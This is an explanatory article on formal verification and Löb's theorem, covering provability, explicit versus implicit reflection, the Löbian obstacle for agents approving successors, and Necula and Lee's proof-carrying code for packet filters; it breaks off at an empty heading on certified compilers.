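# Formally verified and proof-carrying AI agents: which ones rely on trusting their own proofs

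## Proofs, proof checkers and what a formal system cannot prove about itself

Formal verification means proving mathematically, in a form that a computer can check, that a program or design meets a stated requirement. In artificial intelligence, the labels "formally verified" and "proof-carrying" cover quite different arrangements. Some programs come with a proof of their own safety. Some language models write mathematical proofs, which a separate program accepts or rejects. Other systems may act only after proving that the action is permissible. There are also designs, most of them unbuilt, for agents that would have to prove a rewritten version of themselves trustworthy before running it.

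Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, often comes up in discussions of formally verified and proof-carrying agents. It implies, roughly, that a consistent formal system cannot prove the general claim that whatever it proves is true. This is narrower than the claim that no system can trust its own proofs, with which it is easily confused. Whether the theorem applies to a given agent depends on exactly what the agent accepts on the basis of a proof.

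### A derivation, line by line

A formal derivation is a sequence of steps, each an instance of a fixed rule, that a program can check without understanding the subject. A very small one will do as an example. Write 0 for zero and S for "the next number after", so that S0 is one and SS0 is two. Two axioms fix how addition behaves:

- A1: x + 0 = x
- A2: x + Sy = S(x + y)

There are two rules. One allows replacing a variable in an axiom with any expression. The other allows a line s = t to be used to replace s with t in another line.

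Now suppose a programmer has written a program that takes a number x and returns x + S0, and the customer wants a program that returns the next number. As a formula, the customer's wish is x + S0 = Sx. A formula with this job is a specification, the formal statement that a proof has to establish about a program, an action or a result. The derivation takes three lines:

1. x + S0 = S(x + 0), from A2 with 0 in place of y.
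2. x + 0 = x, which is A1 unchanged.
3. x + S0 = Sx, from line 1, writing x for x + 0 as line 2 allows.

A proof checker is a program that decides whether a derivation is valid. For line 1, it takes A2, replaces y with 0 and compares the result with the line, symbol by symbol. It matches line 2 against A1. For line 3, it replaces x + 0 in line 1 with x and compares again. Finally, it compares the last line with the specification. Everything matches, so it accepts the derivation. If line 3 had been x + S0 = SSx, the comparison would have failed at the second S and the checker would have rejected the derivation. None of this requires knowing what a number is. Because x can be any number, the three-line proof covers infinitely many cases, whereas testing covers only those someone tried.

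A proof assistant is software for building long derivations, and programmers call its proof checker the kernel. The kernel is small, and the rest of the software does not need to be trusted because the kernel checks whatever it produces. However, a kernel can have bugs, and it cannot check whether the specification matches what the customer wanted, such as the next number rather than the previous one.

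Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe a proof verifier as an efficient program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "no opinion". If the proof fails, the verifier returns "no opinion" rather than "false", because someone may later find a better proof.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Smith (2009), in *Back to Basics*, a set of lecture notes on Gödel's theorems, breaks the check into a few bounded computations, which confirm that the text is a sequence of well-formed formulas, that each is an axiom or follows by a rule, and that the last is the statement in question. The length of the derivation sets a limit on this work before it starts, but there is no such limit on the work of finding a derivation. A program can always list every possible derivation in order of length and check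 each one. This eventually finds a derivation if one exists, though there is no telling in advance how long it will take, and it runs forever if none exists. Cleverer searches do far better in practice, but once a theory contains a modest amount of arithmetic, no search procedure is guaranteed to stop on every statement.

Finding a proof is therefore separate from checking it. It doesn't matter whether the proof comes from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess, because the checker examines only the derivation.

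### How arithmetic describes its own proofs

A theory T is a set of axioms and rules of inference. "T proves φ", written T ⊢ φ, means that a derivation of φ from T's axioms exists, whether or not anyone has found it. T is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, written ⊥, which can be taken to be the sentence 0 = S0. T is sound if everything it proves is true. The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms like A1 and A2 for addition and multiplication, plus induction.

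In 1931 Kurt Gödel gave every formula, and every sequence of formulas, a code number. Checking a derivation then becomes a calculation on numbers, which a theory of arithmetic can describe. There is a formula Prf(m, n) which is true when m codes a derivation in T of the formula with code n. For any two particular numbers m and n, T proves Prf(m, n) if m codes such a derivation, and proves its negation if not. The formula therefore expresses T's proof checker within T itself. Smith notes that even Robinson arithmetic, which is Peano arithmetic without induction (plus one small axiom), is strong enough for this.

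Putting "there is some x such that" in front of that formula gives the provability predicate. Logicians abbreviate it with a box, so □φ means "some number codes a derivation of φ in T". Someone who asserts □φ says that a derivation exists but doesn't supply it, and nearly everything below depends on the difference between asserting that a derivation exists and supplying one.

For Peano arithmetic and anything stronger, the box satisfies three derivability conditions:

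- C1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Given an actual derivation of φ, the calculation that checks it goes through inside T, so T proves that a derivation exists.
- C2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Put a derivation of φ → ψ and a derivation of φ end to end, add ψ as the last line, and the result is a derivation of ψ.
- C3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is C1 over again, except that now T itself proves it.

C1 applies only to sentences that T proves. It does not imply the formula φ → □φ, which would mean that φ could be true only if it were provable. C3 takes the most work to prove, because the argument needs induction, which Robinson arithmetic lacks. The conditions grew out of a more complicated set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays introduced in 1939. Löb's paper lists five, and later logicians kept the three above.

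### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Self-reference comes from the diagonal lemma. For any property of code numbers that T can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code number has that property. The sentence is built from the formula "putting the number x into the formula with code number x gives a sentence whose code number has the property" by replacing x with that formula's own code number. The resulting sentence is about the result of a substitution, and that result is the sentence itself.

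With "is not provable in T" as the property, the lemma yields a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. Suppose T proved G. Then by C1 it would prove □G, and by the equivalence it would prove ¬□G, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. This is half of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. (The other half, that T does not refute G either, needs an assumption slightly stronger than consistency.)

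The second theorem follows because that argument is elementary enough to carry out inside T. Let Con stand for ¬□⊥, the sentence expressing that T does not prove a contradiction. The essential step, as *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen, 1998) explains, is to prove Con → G inside T. If T also proved Con, it would prove G, which a consistent T does not. Therefore, a consistent theory containing enough elementary arithmetic does not prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds that this result concerns only derivability in the system itself.

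A theory's inability to prove its own consistency is a smaller loss than people tend to suppose. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency, so such a proof would not reassure anyone who already had doubts. If Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to the theory, the proof would in fact show that the theory is inconsistent.

A theory can appear to prove its own consistency if "provable" is redefined. Smith works through a remark of Gödel's in which a derivation of φ counts only if no derivation with a smaller code number ends in the direct contradictory of φ. In a consistent theory, every derivation still counts, so the redefinition changes nothing. Peano arithmetic does prove that, in this new sense, no sentence and its negation are both provable in Peano arithmetic. But the same argument works for every theory, including inconsistent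 ones, because the definition discards whichever of two contradictory derivations has the larger code number. The proof is therefore no evidence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The redefined predicate cannot satisfy all three derivability conditions, and C2 is one that fails, because φ and φ → ψ can both have derivations that count while ψ has none.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. At first sight, such a sentence could be either true and provable or false and unprovable without contradiction.

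Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that Henkin's sentence is always provable. He did this by proving a much more general result, Löb's theorem, which he acknowledged the journal's referee had suggested. The formula □φ → φ, "if φ is provable in T, then φ", is called the reflection principle for φ. By Löb's theorem, if T proves the reflection principle for φ, then T proves φ. T proves that Henkin's sentence is equivalent to its own provability, and one direction of this equivalence is the sentence's reflection principle, so T also proves the sentence.

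The same paper gives an ordinary-language paradox from which the proof comes. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose B is true. Then what it states holds, and its "if" clause holds too, so A is true. This shows that if B is true then A is true, which is exactly what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A was. Replacing "true" with "provable in T" gives the theorem. The new argument needs the reflection principle at one step, to get from "φ is provable" to φ.

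Every line of the derivation below, which follows Smith, is a theorem of T. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ".

1. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
3. ψ → (□ψ → φ), one direction of line 2.
4. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 3 by C1.
5. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 4 by C2.
6. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 5 by C2 again.
7. □ψ → □□ψ, which is C3.
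8. □ψ → □φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. □ψ → φ, from lines 8 and 1.
10. ψ, from line 9 and the other direction of line 2.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by C1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 2 to 8 hold for every φ without the assumption. The proof uses the assumption only once, in line 9, and derives φ three lines later.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction, ⊥. The reflection principle for ⊥ is □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement Con that T is consistent. So if T proves Con, T also proves ⊥ by Löb's theorem and is therefore inconsistent.

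Every actual derivation of φ in T establishes φ in T, but T cannot in general prove that φ holds if φ is provable, because "provable" means only that some number codes a derivation. Peano arithmetic provides an example. Adding the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent gives a consistent theory, because Peano arithmetic does not prove its own consistency. The new theory proves that some number codes a derivation of 0 = S0, but it also proves separately for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on that this number does not code one. The theory is wrong about the whole numbers, yet it is consistent with the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Those axioms therefore do not suffice to get from "there is a derivation" to a derivation that someone could write down.

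The twelve-line proof does not depend on reading the box as provability. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) lists what the proof needs, namely the three derivability conditions and a self-referential sentence of the right form, and then reads the box as "the agent knows that". Most logics of knowledge have the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every statement, and Ahrenbach concludes that these logics cannot describe agents able to reflect on themselves. This conclusion depends heavily on having the self-referential sentence. The usual logics leave that sentence out and are consistent. The list is also useful for systems other than logics of knowledge, because it shows what to check for before applying Löb's theorem. If a system lacks something on the list, this proof fails, but the conclusion may still hold.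 For example, Robinson arithmetic is too weak to prove the derivability conditions, but it still does not prove its own consistency.

### What the theorem forbids and what it leaves open

A consistent theory T whose provability predicate satisfies C1 to C3 does not prove □φ → φ for any φ that it does not already prove. Where T proves φ, the reflection principle follows trivially. Where T refutes φ, the principle amounts to ¬□φ, "φ is not provable", and T proves no sentence of that form. A contradiction implies everything, so if even one sentence is unprovable, T is consistent. T can reproduce this reasoning, so a proof of ¬□φ would give a proof of Con. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that 2 + 2 ≠ 5 but does not prove that it has no proof of 2 + 2 = 5.

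A system can still accept a statement after checking a particular derivation of it. For each specific number m, T proves "if m codes a derivation of φ, then φ". If m does code a derivation of φ, T proves φ, and if it does not, T proves that it does not, so the conditional follows either way. T does not in general prove the single sentence that replaces m with "some number". A system that checks each derivation before accepting its conclusion needs only the sentences about specific numbers. A system needs the general sentence when it must approve conclusions in advance, without seeing their derivations, as when an agent must vouch for a successor that will reason in the same theory. Grigoryan (2026), in *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, and others call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

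The theorem also doesn't stop T from being sound. Everything Peano arithmetic proves is true of the whole numbers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, so every instance of its reflection principle is true too, though most are unprovable in Peano arithmetic. T can also prove a good deal about this limitation. For example, Peano arithmetic proves a formalized version of Löb's theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Proof assistants are in a similar position. *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant* (Popescu and Traytel, 2021) develops both of Gödel's theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL without paradox.

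Someone outside T can believe that T is sound and, as Smith describes, act on that belief. Such a person thinks each instance of □φ → φ is true, so they can adopt the instances as new axioms. If they are right about T, the enlarged theory is still sound. It proves T's consistency immediately, because one of the new axioms is □⊥ → ⊥.

She may not need so many axioms. Many useful statements are Π₁ sentences, which claim that every number passes a test requiring only a bounded calculation. Examples are Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and the specification x + S0 = Sx. If T is consistent, every Π₁ sentence it proves is true. If T proved a false one, some number would fail the test, T could also prove that failure by calculation, and T would be inconsistent. Smith shows that adding the one axiom Con to T has exactly the same effect as adding the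 reflection principle for every Π₁ sentence. Consistency does not guarantee the truth of claims that something exists. The enlarged arithmetic with the false axiom is consistent, yet it proves that a derivation of 0 = S0 exists.

A stronger theory can also prove T sound. Standard set theory proves that all the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true, without taking this as an axiom. Peano arithmetic cannot prove set theory consistent in return. Any contradiction in Peano arithmetic would also be a contradiction in set theory, so Peano arithmetic would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Set theory does not prove its own consistency either, so the same question arises for it. A person who seriously doubted arithmetic would get little comfort from set theory, which assumes more. At some point, confidence has to rest on something other than a proof in a stronger theory.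 Mathematicians believe that set theory is consistent, and, as Grigoryan observes, they have to justify that belief from outside the system.

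## Four questions that show what a system trusts

Two systems can run the same proof checker on the same theory and still rely on it in very different ways. Löb's theorem may be a serious obstacle for one of them and have no bearing on the other. Four questions bring out the difference:

1. What does the system accept: a theorem, a program, an action or a change to itself?
2. On what ground does it accept this: a full derivation, a derivation that rests on unproved assumptions or a model's verdict, or tests and rules?
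3. Does the checker examine the derivation, or does the system assume that one exists or will exist?
4. Who vouches for the checker's soundness: people outside the system, a stronger theory, or the system itself?

Löb's theorem matters only if the system relies on derivations that its checker has not examined. The answers to the other questions show what else has to be correct.

### What the system accepts, and on what ground

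A system's acceptance rule is the condition under which it uses a result, runs a program, takes an action or changes itself. If the rule requires a proof, the proof obligation is the statement that must be proved. For a program, the obligation usually covers every input the program might receive. For an action, it covers what that action does in the current situation. For a change to the system, it may cover everything the changed system will ever do, including accepting proofs that nobody has written yet.

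A derivation often needs premises from elsewhere. For example, a proof that a payment fits a budget depends on how much the agent has already spent. The checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premise, but not that the premise is true. Sometimes a language model supplies the premise. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the two parties to a contract appoint a model whose hotel ratings count as true. Such a system checks the derivation but accepts the rating because the model gave it.

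Tests and fixed rules involve no derivation, and some mathematical arguments aren't derivations either. Christiano and colleagues discuss estimates that treat two facts as independent until someone finds a connection. A number near N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so treating the primality of x and x + 2 as independent gives roughly N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 2 up to N, and infinitely many in all. The same reasoning wrongly implies that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, even though one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A new argument can overturn an estimate of this kind, so a system that acts on such an estimate is acting without a derivation.

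### A particular derivation and some derivation

A theory T proves Prf(d, φ) → φ, "if d is a derivation of φ, then φ", for every particular sequence of formulas d and every sentence φ. The logician Sergei Artemov calls this principle explicit reflection in *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification* (1999). He proves it by running the proof checker on d and φ. If the checker accepts, T proves φ, and if it rejects, T refutes Prf(d, φ), so the conditional follows either way.

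For example, let d be the three-line derivation of x + S0 = Sx from the previous section. If φ is x + S0 = Sx, the checker accepts and the first case applies. If φ is x + S0 = SSx, the checker rejects because the last line doesn't match, and the second case applies. Neither case assumes that T is sound, or even consistent. The argument also gives a procedure for turning any d and φ into a derivation of the conditional.

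If we replace d with "some derivation", the sentence becomes □φ → φ, the reflection principle from the previous section, which Artemov calls implicit reflection. The argument by cases no longer works because there is no particular d to run the checker on. One could search for a derivation, but the search might never end. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ.

Artemov (1998), in *Explicit Provability*, traces the problem to the words "there is" inside the box. For example, as the previous section showed, Peano arithmetic's axioms allow a "nonstandard" number that satisfies the formula for "codes a derivation" but doesn't code an actual derivation.

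Explicit reflection does not lead to Löb's conclusion. Line 9 of the twelve-line proof applies the reflection principle to a derivation of φ built from a derivation of ψ. The derivation of ψ is unspecified, so the derivation of φ is too. Explicit reflection consists of sentences about particular derivations, so it does not cover this step.

Gödel encountered this distinction. In 1933 he proposed a calculus of provability with □F → F as an axiom and a rule that puts a box in front of any theorem. If the box means "provable in Peano arithmetic", the calculus implies that arithmetic proves its own consistency, which contradicts his second incompleteness theorem. In a 1938 lecture he sketched an alternative based on statements of the form "t is a proof of F". *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) reports that the lecture was not published until 1995, by which time others had independently noticed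 that explicit reflection is provable.

Artemov's logic of proofs carries out this idea. It writes t:F for "t is a proof of F" and adds these axioms to ordinary propositional logic:

- t:F → F
- t:(F → G) → (s:F → (t·s):G)
- t:F → !t:(t:F)
- s:F → (s + t):F, and t:F → (s + t):F

The term t·s stands for the proof obtained by applying t to s, so the second axiom is an explicit version of the derivability condition C2. The term !t stands for a proof that t is a proof of F, as in C3, and s + t proves whatever s or t proves. The first axiom is explicit reflection, and the argument by cases shows that Peano arithmetic proves every instance of it. Artemov also shows that every theorem of Gödel's calculus becomes a theorem of the logic of proofs when suitable proof terms replace the boxes. Gödel's axiom is therefore acceptable if each box stands for a proof someone can produce.

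### Acting on the news that a proof exists

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) illustrates the distinction with a machine that is allowed to perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. To save time, the machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable, but it cannot infer A from that. It has to fetch the derivation and check it line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

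Explicit reflection doesn't save the machine any work, because if d is a valid derivation of A, the recipe for proving Prf(d, A) → A uses d itself. Weaver also considers an astronomically long derivation whose existence has a short proof. The machine can prove that the derivation exists, and may even have a program that would write it out, but could never finish checking it.

The designer can avoid both problems by letting the machine act on a proof of either A or "A is provable". Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, but it does prevent the machine from proving in its own theory that the wider rule is safe in general, so the designer has to take responsibility for its safety. The wider rule still leaves gaps. For example, the machine might prove "A, or A is provable" without being able to prove either half.

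In Weaver's other example, A(n) is the statement that the number n does not code a derivation of 0 = S0. The theory proves that, for every n, A(n) is provable. If n does not code such a derivation, a calculation proves A(n). If n does code one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). Yet a consistent theory does not prove "for every n, A(n)", because that is the statement of its own consistency.

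Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that this gap allows a theory to prove its own consistency. He uses what he calls a selector proof, which consists of a program that produces a derivation of A(n) for each n, and a single derivation in the theory showing that the program always succeeds. His program measures the complexity of the formulas in derivation n and constructs a definition of truth that covers formulas up to that complexity. It then shows that every line of the derivation is true under this definition, whereas 0 = S0 is not. Artemov concludes that Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency in the sense David Hilbert originally intended, and that no logical barrier prevents AI systems from verifying their actual derivations.

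Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem. The derivations his program produces need more and more of arithmetic's axioms as the formulas become more complicated. If a fixed finite set of axioms were enough for all of them, Peano arithmetic would prove the usual consistency sentence, Con, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Gadsby (2025) reports another limit in *Properties of Selector Proofs* and credits it to Kurahashi and Sinclaire. As Artemov states it, Peano arithmetic has no selector proof of the consistency of any theory that includes both Peano arithmetic and Con.

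The result is less useful to an agent than Artemov's conclusion suggests. Weaver's argument by cases also gives a selector proof, and it would work just as well in an inconsistent theory. Artemov excludes it as "gerrymandered" because no genuine argument for consistency lies behind it, so a selector proof has to pass an informal test as well as a formal one. He replies, fairly, that logicians also use informal judgement when they decide that Con expresses consistency and a contrived substitute does not. But an agent that already has a derivation can check whether it ends in 0 = S0 by reading the last line. Before it delegates, the agent needs a general statement about derivations it has not seen. Getting from "every A(n) has a derivation" to "every A(n) is true" again requires the reflection principle.

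### Changing the rules without trusting unseen proofs

A system can change itself without running into Löb's theorem. Artemov compares two ways to justify adding a new rule of inference, "from G, infer F", to a proof system.

One way to justify a new rule is to prove □G → □F, which says that F is provable if G is. To add rules this way, the system must be able to move from a proof of □F to F itself. Artemov shows that a system satisfying a condition slightly stronger than consistency cannot prove that this move is always safe. Assuming that it is safe produces a stronger system, for which the same question arises, and repeating this step builds what he calls a reflection tower. A natural theory that justified the whole tower would contain every true Π₁ sentence, and no program could list all its theorems.

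The other way is to specify a function f and prove that it turns any derivation y of G into a derivation f(y) of F. A program can then rewrite any derivation that uses the new rule as one that uses only the old rules. The original system can prove that this rewriting always works, so the change needs no extra assumption. A useful question about a proposed change is therefore whether it comes with a way to turn each new proof into an old one, or only with a claim that an old proof exists.

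### Who vouches for the checker

A system that accepts derivations depends on their soundness even if it never proves anything about soundness. Artemov starts from the principle that a verified fact deserves no more confidence than the system that verified it. He counts any assumptions made in reasoning about that system as part of it.

His example is a researcher who wants to show that Peano arithmetic proves "F is provable", but has proved "F is provable" only in set theory. If that theorem of set theory is true, a derivation of F exists, and Peano arithmetic can confirm this by calculation. The conclusion about arithmetic therefore assumes that a derivation exists when set theory proves that one does. This is a stronger assumption than set theory's consistency, and it would be misleading to report the result as resting on arithmetic alone.

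People usually vouch for a checker by studying its logic and keeping its code short, but neither is enough by itself. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound (2015)*, which describes a proof assistant with a machine-checked soundness proof, separately considers the logic, whether the prover follows that logic, and the runtime that executes the prover. The runtime is especially hard to vouch for because it may be megabytes of code that also depends on the operating system.

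A theory can also prove that a different theory's theorems are true. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes work by Fallenstein and Kumar on HOL, a proof system for higher-order logic. They construct a model of HOL inside HOL and show that, for statements of a certain kind, whatever the inner copy proves is true in the outer one. The two copies look so similar that this is easy to mistake for a system proving that its own theorems are true. Checking whether the outer system uses an assumption that the inner one lacks distinguishes the two cases.

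### The four classes, with a budget of 100

A hypothetical agent has a budget of 100 and two payments to make, one of 60 and one of 50. Either payment alone fits the budget, but together they come to 110. A program called the wallet holds the money. If the agent has already spent s, the proof obligation for a new payment p is s + p ≤ 100. The theory T is Peano arithmetic.

**Explicit-proof acceptance** means accepting a statement after checking a specific derivation of it. The agent asks to pay 60 and sends a derivation of 0 + 60 ≤ 100. The wallet checks it, makes the payment and records that 60 is gone. For the payment of 50, the obligation is 60 + 50 ≤ 100. This is false, so T cannot derive it if T is consistent. The agent might send a valid derivation of 50 ≤ 100 instead, but the wallet rejects it because its last line is not the obligation. If T were inconsistent, the agent could derive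 the false obligation and overspend. The wallet therefore depends on T being consistent, but it doesn't need T to prove that T is sound, so Löb's theorem does not affect it.

**Relative trust** means trusting one proof system because another one, stronger or more basic, has proved something about it. Suppose full derivations are too slow, so the wallet switches to a small proof system that handles only sums and issues short certificates. Once T has proved that the small system certifies only true statements, the wallet accepts a certificate in place of a derivation in T. It pays the 60, and no certificate for the 50 exists. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this either, because T has proved something about a weaker system, not about itself.

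**Provability-based self-trust** means accepting in advance whatever one's own proof system, or an equally strong one, will prove. After paying the 60, the agent may hand the wallet to a successor only if the agent proves that total spending will stay within 100. The successor will make any payment p once it has proved 60 + p ≤ 100 in T, and the agent also reasons in T.

To rule out the payment of 50, the agent has to prove in T that 60 + 50 ≤ 100 has no proof in T. A consistent T can prove that 60 + 50 is over 100, but it cannot prove that the inequality has no proof, as with 2 + 2 = 5 in the previous section. The agent therefore cannot approve the successor, even though a successor with a sound theory and a working checker would never overspend.

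The difficulty comes from the words "once it has proved". If the successor added up the payments and compared the total with 100, T could easily prove that it would stay within budget. The agent could also keep the original wallet, so that the successor had to submit a derivation for each payment, which would be explicit-proof acceptance again. T cannot prove that the original wallet will never overspend, for the same reason that it cannot prove this of the successor. But the wallet works without that theorem because its acceptance rule doesn't require it. Anyone who wants the guarantee can prove it in a stronger theory.

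**Acceptance without derivation** covers everything a system accepts because of tests, fixed rules, scores or a model's judgement. Suppose the wallet refuses any single payment above 75. It then makes both payments, and the agent spends 110. A rule that adds up the payments would have stopped the second one. A language model asked whether 50 fits a budget of 100 might say yes because it fails to count the 60 already spent. None of these cases involves a derivation, so neither the soundness of a proof system nor Löb's theorem is relevant.

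| Class | Signs by which to recognise it | What happens with the budget | Does Löb's theorem matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit-proof acceptance | A derivation accompanies each item, and a checker goes through all of it before the system accepts the item | The wallet pays 60 on a checked derivation, and the 50 has none | No |
| Relative trust | A theorem in one proof system justifies relying on another, and the two systems are different | The wallet pays 60 on a certificate from a small system that T has proved sound | No, unless the two systems turn out to be equally strong |
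| Provability-based self-trust | The rule covers "whatever it proves", including future proofs, and the same or an equally strong theory does the proving | The agent cannot approve a successor that pays on proofs in T | Yes, if the agent must prove in its own theory that this trust is justified |
| Acceptance without derivation | Tests, fixed rules, scores or a model's judgement decide | A limit of 75 per payment lets both payments through | No |

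One system can belong to several classes. For example, a programmer might prove that a wallet's rule for adding up payments is correct and have a proof checker confirm the proof before installing the rule. The wallet would then have accepted the rule by explicit proof, but it would make each payment without a derivation. If a model reported the amount already spent, that figure would also have no derivation. The four questions therefore apply separately to each thing that a system accepts.

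## Judging programs that come with a proof

Operating systems sometimes have to run untrusted code, and network monitoring is the classic example. Every arriving packet passes through the operating system's kernel, the part with access to all memory (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant), but a monitoring program needs only a few packets. Handing over every packet would be slow, so operating systems let the program install a small filter inside the kernel. A faulty or malicious filter could overwrite anything in memory.

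In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that whoever supplies a filter to an operating system should also supply a formal proof that it is safe. They called the combination proof-carrying code. The operating system checks the proof once, when it loads the filter, and then runs the filter at full speed without further checks. It doesn't need to know who wrote the filter. A digital signature identifies the author but doesn't show that the filter is safe, since even an honest author can make mistakes.

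### From code to checked proof

The operating system, as the code consumer, publishes a safety policy with three parts. A precondition states what will be true when the filter starts. A set of axioms and rules defines what counts as a proof. A program called the verification-condition generator reads machine code and outputs the formula that must be proved. The supplier, or code producer, proves this formula and sends the proof with the code.

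Necula and Lee's policy lets a filter read the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, so that it always finishes. When the filter starts, register r1 holds the packet's address and r2 its length in bytes. Writing rd(a) for "it is safe to read the eight-byte word at address a", two clauses of the precondition are enough for a small example:

- P1: r2 ≥ 64
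- P2: for every i, if 0 ≤ i < r2 and i is a multiple of 8, then rd(r1 + i)

The packet is in effect an array of eight-byte words, with at least eight of them. This filter reads the second one:

1. LDQ r0, 8(r1), which loads into r0 the word 8 bytes past the address in r1.
2. RET, which returns.

The generator works backwards. RET adds no condition, because this policy demands nothing of the final state. LDQ adds rd(r1 + 8). The obligation is therefore that, for all register values and memory contents, the precondition implies rd(r1 + 8). The derivation is short:

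1. r2 ≥ 64, from P1.
2. 0 ≤ 8 < r2, from line 1 by arithmetic.
3. 8 is a multiple of 8, by arithmetic.
4. rd(r1 + 8), from P2 with 8 in place of i, using lines 2 and 3.

When the operating system receives the filter, it runs the generator again on the code that arrived and checks the derivation against the resulting obligation. If someone has changed the 8 in the code to 4096, the obligation becomes rd(r1 + 4096), the derivation no longer matches, and the operating system rejects the filter. Changing r0 to r4 doesn't affect the obligation, so the altered filter passes. It is still safe, which is all the policy covers, but it puts the word in the wrong register and will give wrong answers.

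A filter that reads the ninth word, at offset 64, has no valid proof, since a 64-byte packet has only eight words. Its author can add an instruction that skips the load when the packet is too short, which means an extra comparison for every packet. The generator treats the two branches separately and gives each one the outcome of the comparison as an extra premise. The proof for the branch with the load must then establish rd(r1 + 64), which follows from P2 and the premise 64 < r2.

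Necula and Lee also prove a safety theorem that connects these formulas to running code. By this theorem, the filter never makes a forbidden memory access if the obligation has a derivation and the precondition holds at the start. The theorem contains a reflection principle for the policy's logic, but Necula and Lee prove it in ordinary mathematics, outside that logic, which is relative trust. The operating system doesn't have to prove the theorem and only checks a particular derivation, which is explicit-proof acceptance.

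### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. The proofs were about three times as large as the code.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | One-time check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
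| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

They ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The filters were about ten times as fast as equivalents for the BSD Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs. They were about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, a 1997 follow-up, Necula adds that they were twice as fast as filters written in the safe part of Modula-3. The TCP filter saved enough time to make up for checking its proof after 1,200 packets when compared with the BSD Packet Filter, and after 28,000 when compared with software fault isolation. At the network's usual rate of about 1,000 packets a second, 28,000 packets take under half a minute.

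All four programs were very small, and none had a loop. For a separate 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, Necula and Lee had to write by hand the loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. They regarded finding invariants as the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. Proofs can in principle grow exponentially with program size, although theirs did not. Necula admits he chose the arithmetic axioms "a bit haphazardly", adding more as the need arose. A false axiom could have let an unsafe filter through with a valid proof.

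### What foundational proof-carrying code removed

The program that checked these derivations took about five pages of C, but the trusted base also included the obligation generator. If the generator has a bug, the producer proves, and the consumer checks, the wrong formula. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, reports that the generator in one later system ran to 23,000 lines of C. Such systems also relied on built-in rules about data types, which people had proved sound on paper, sometimes only for a simplified version.

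Appel's foundational form of proof-carrying code removes both the generator and the built-in typing rules from the trusted base. The consumer defines, in higher-order logic, what each machine instruction does to the registers and memory. Under this definition, a forbidden action, such as loading from an unreadable address, has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state, and the producer must prove this about the numbers that make up the machine code. Typing rules are still useful for finding such proofs, but the producer now has to prove them as lemmas and send those proofs too. This is relative trust again, because the typing rules are proved in a much stronger system, higher-order logic, which people still have to vouch for.

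*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a version for the Sparc processor with a trusted base of under 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for an earlier proof-carrying system for Java. Of those 2,700 lines, 1,865 define the safety theorem, mostly by describing what Sparc instructions do. No proof checker can confirm that these definitions are right. The consumer has to set both the theorem's statement and the axioms, because an outsider who could add axioms could add one that proves everything.

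### Certified and certifying compilers

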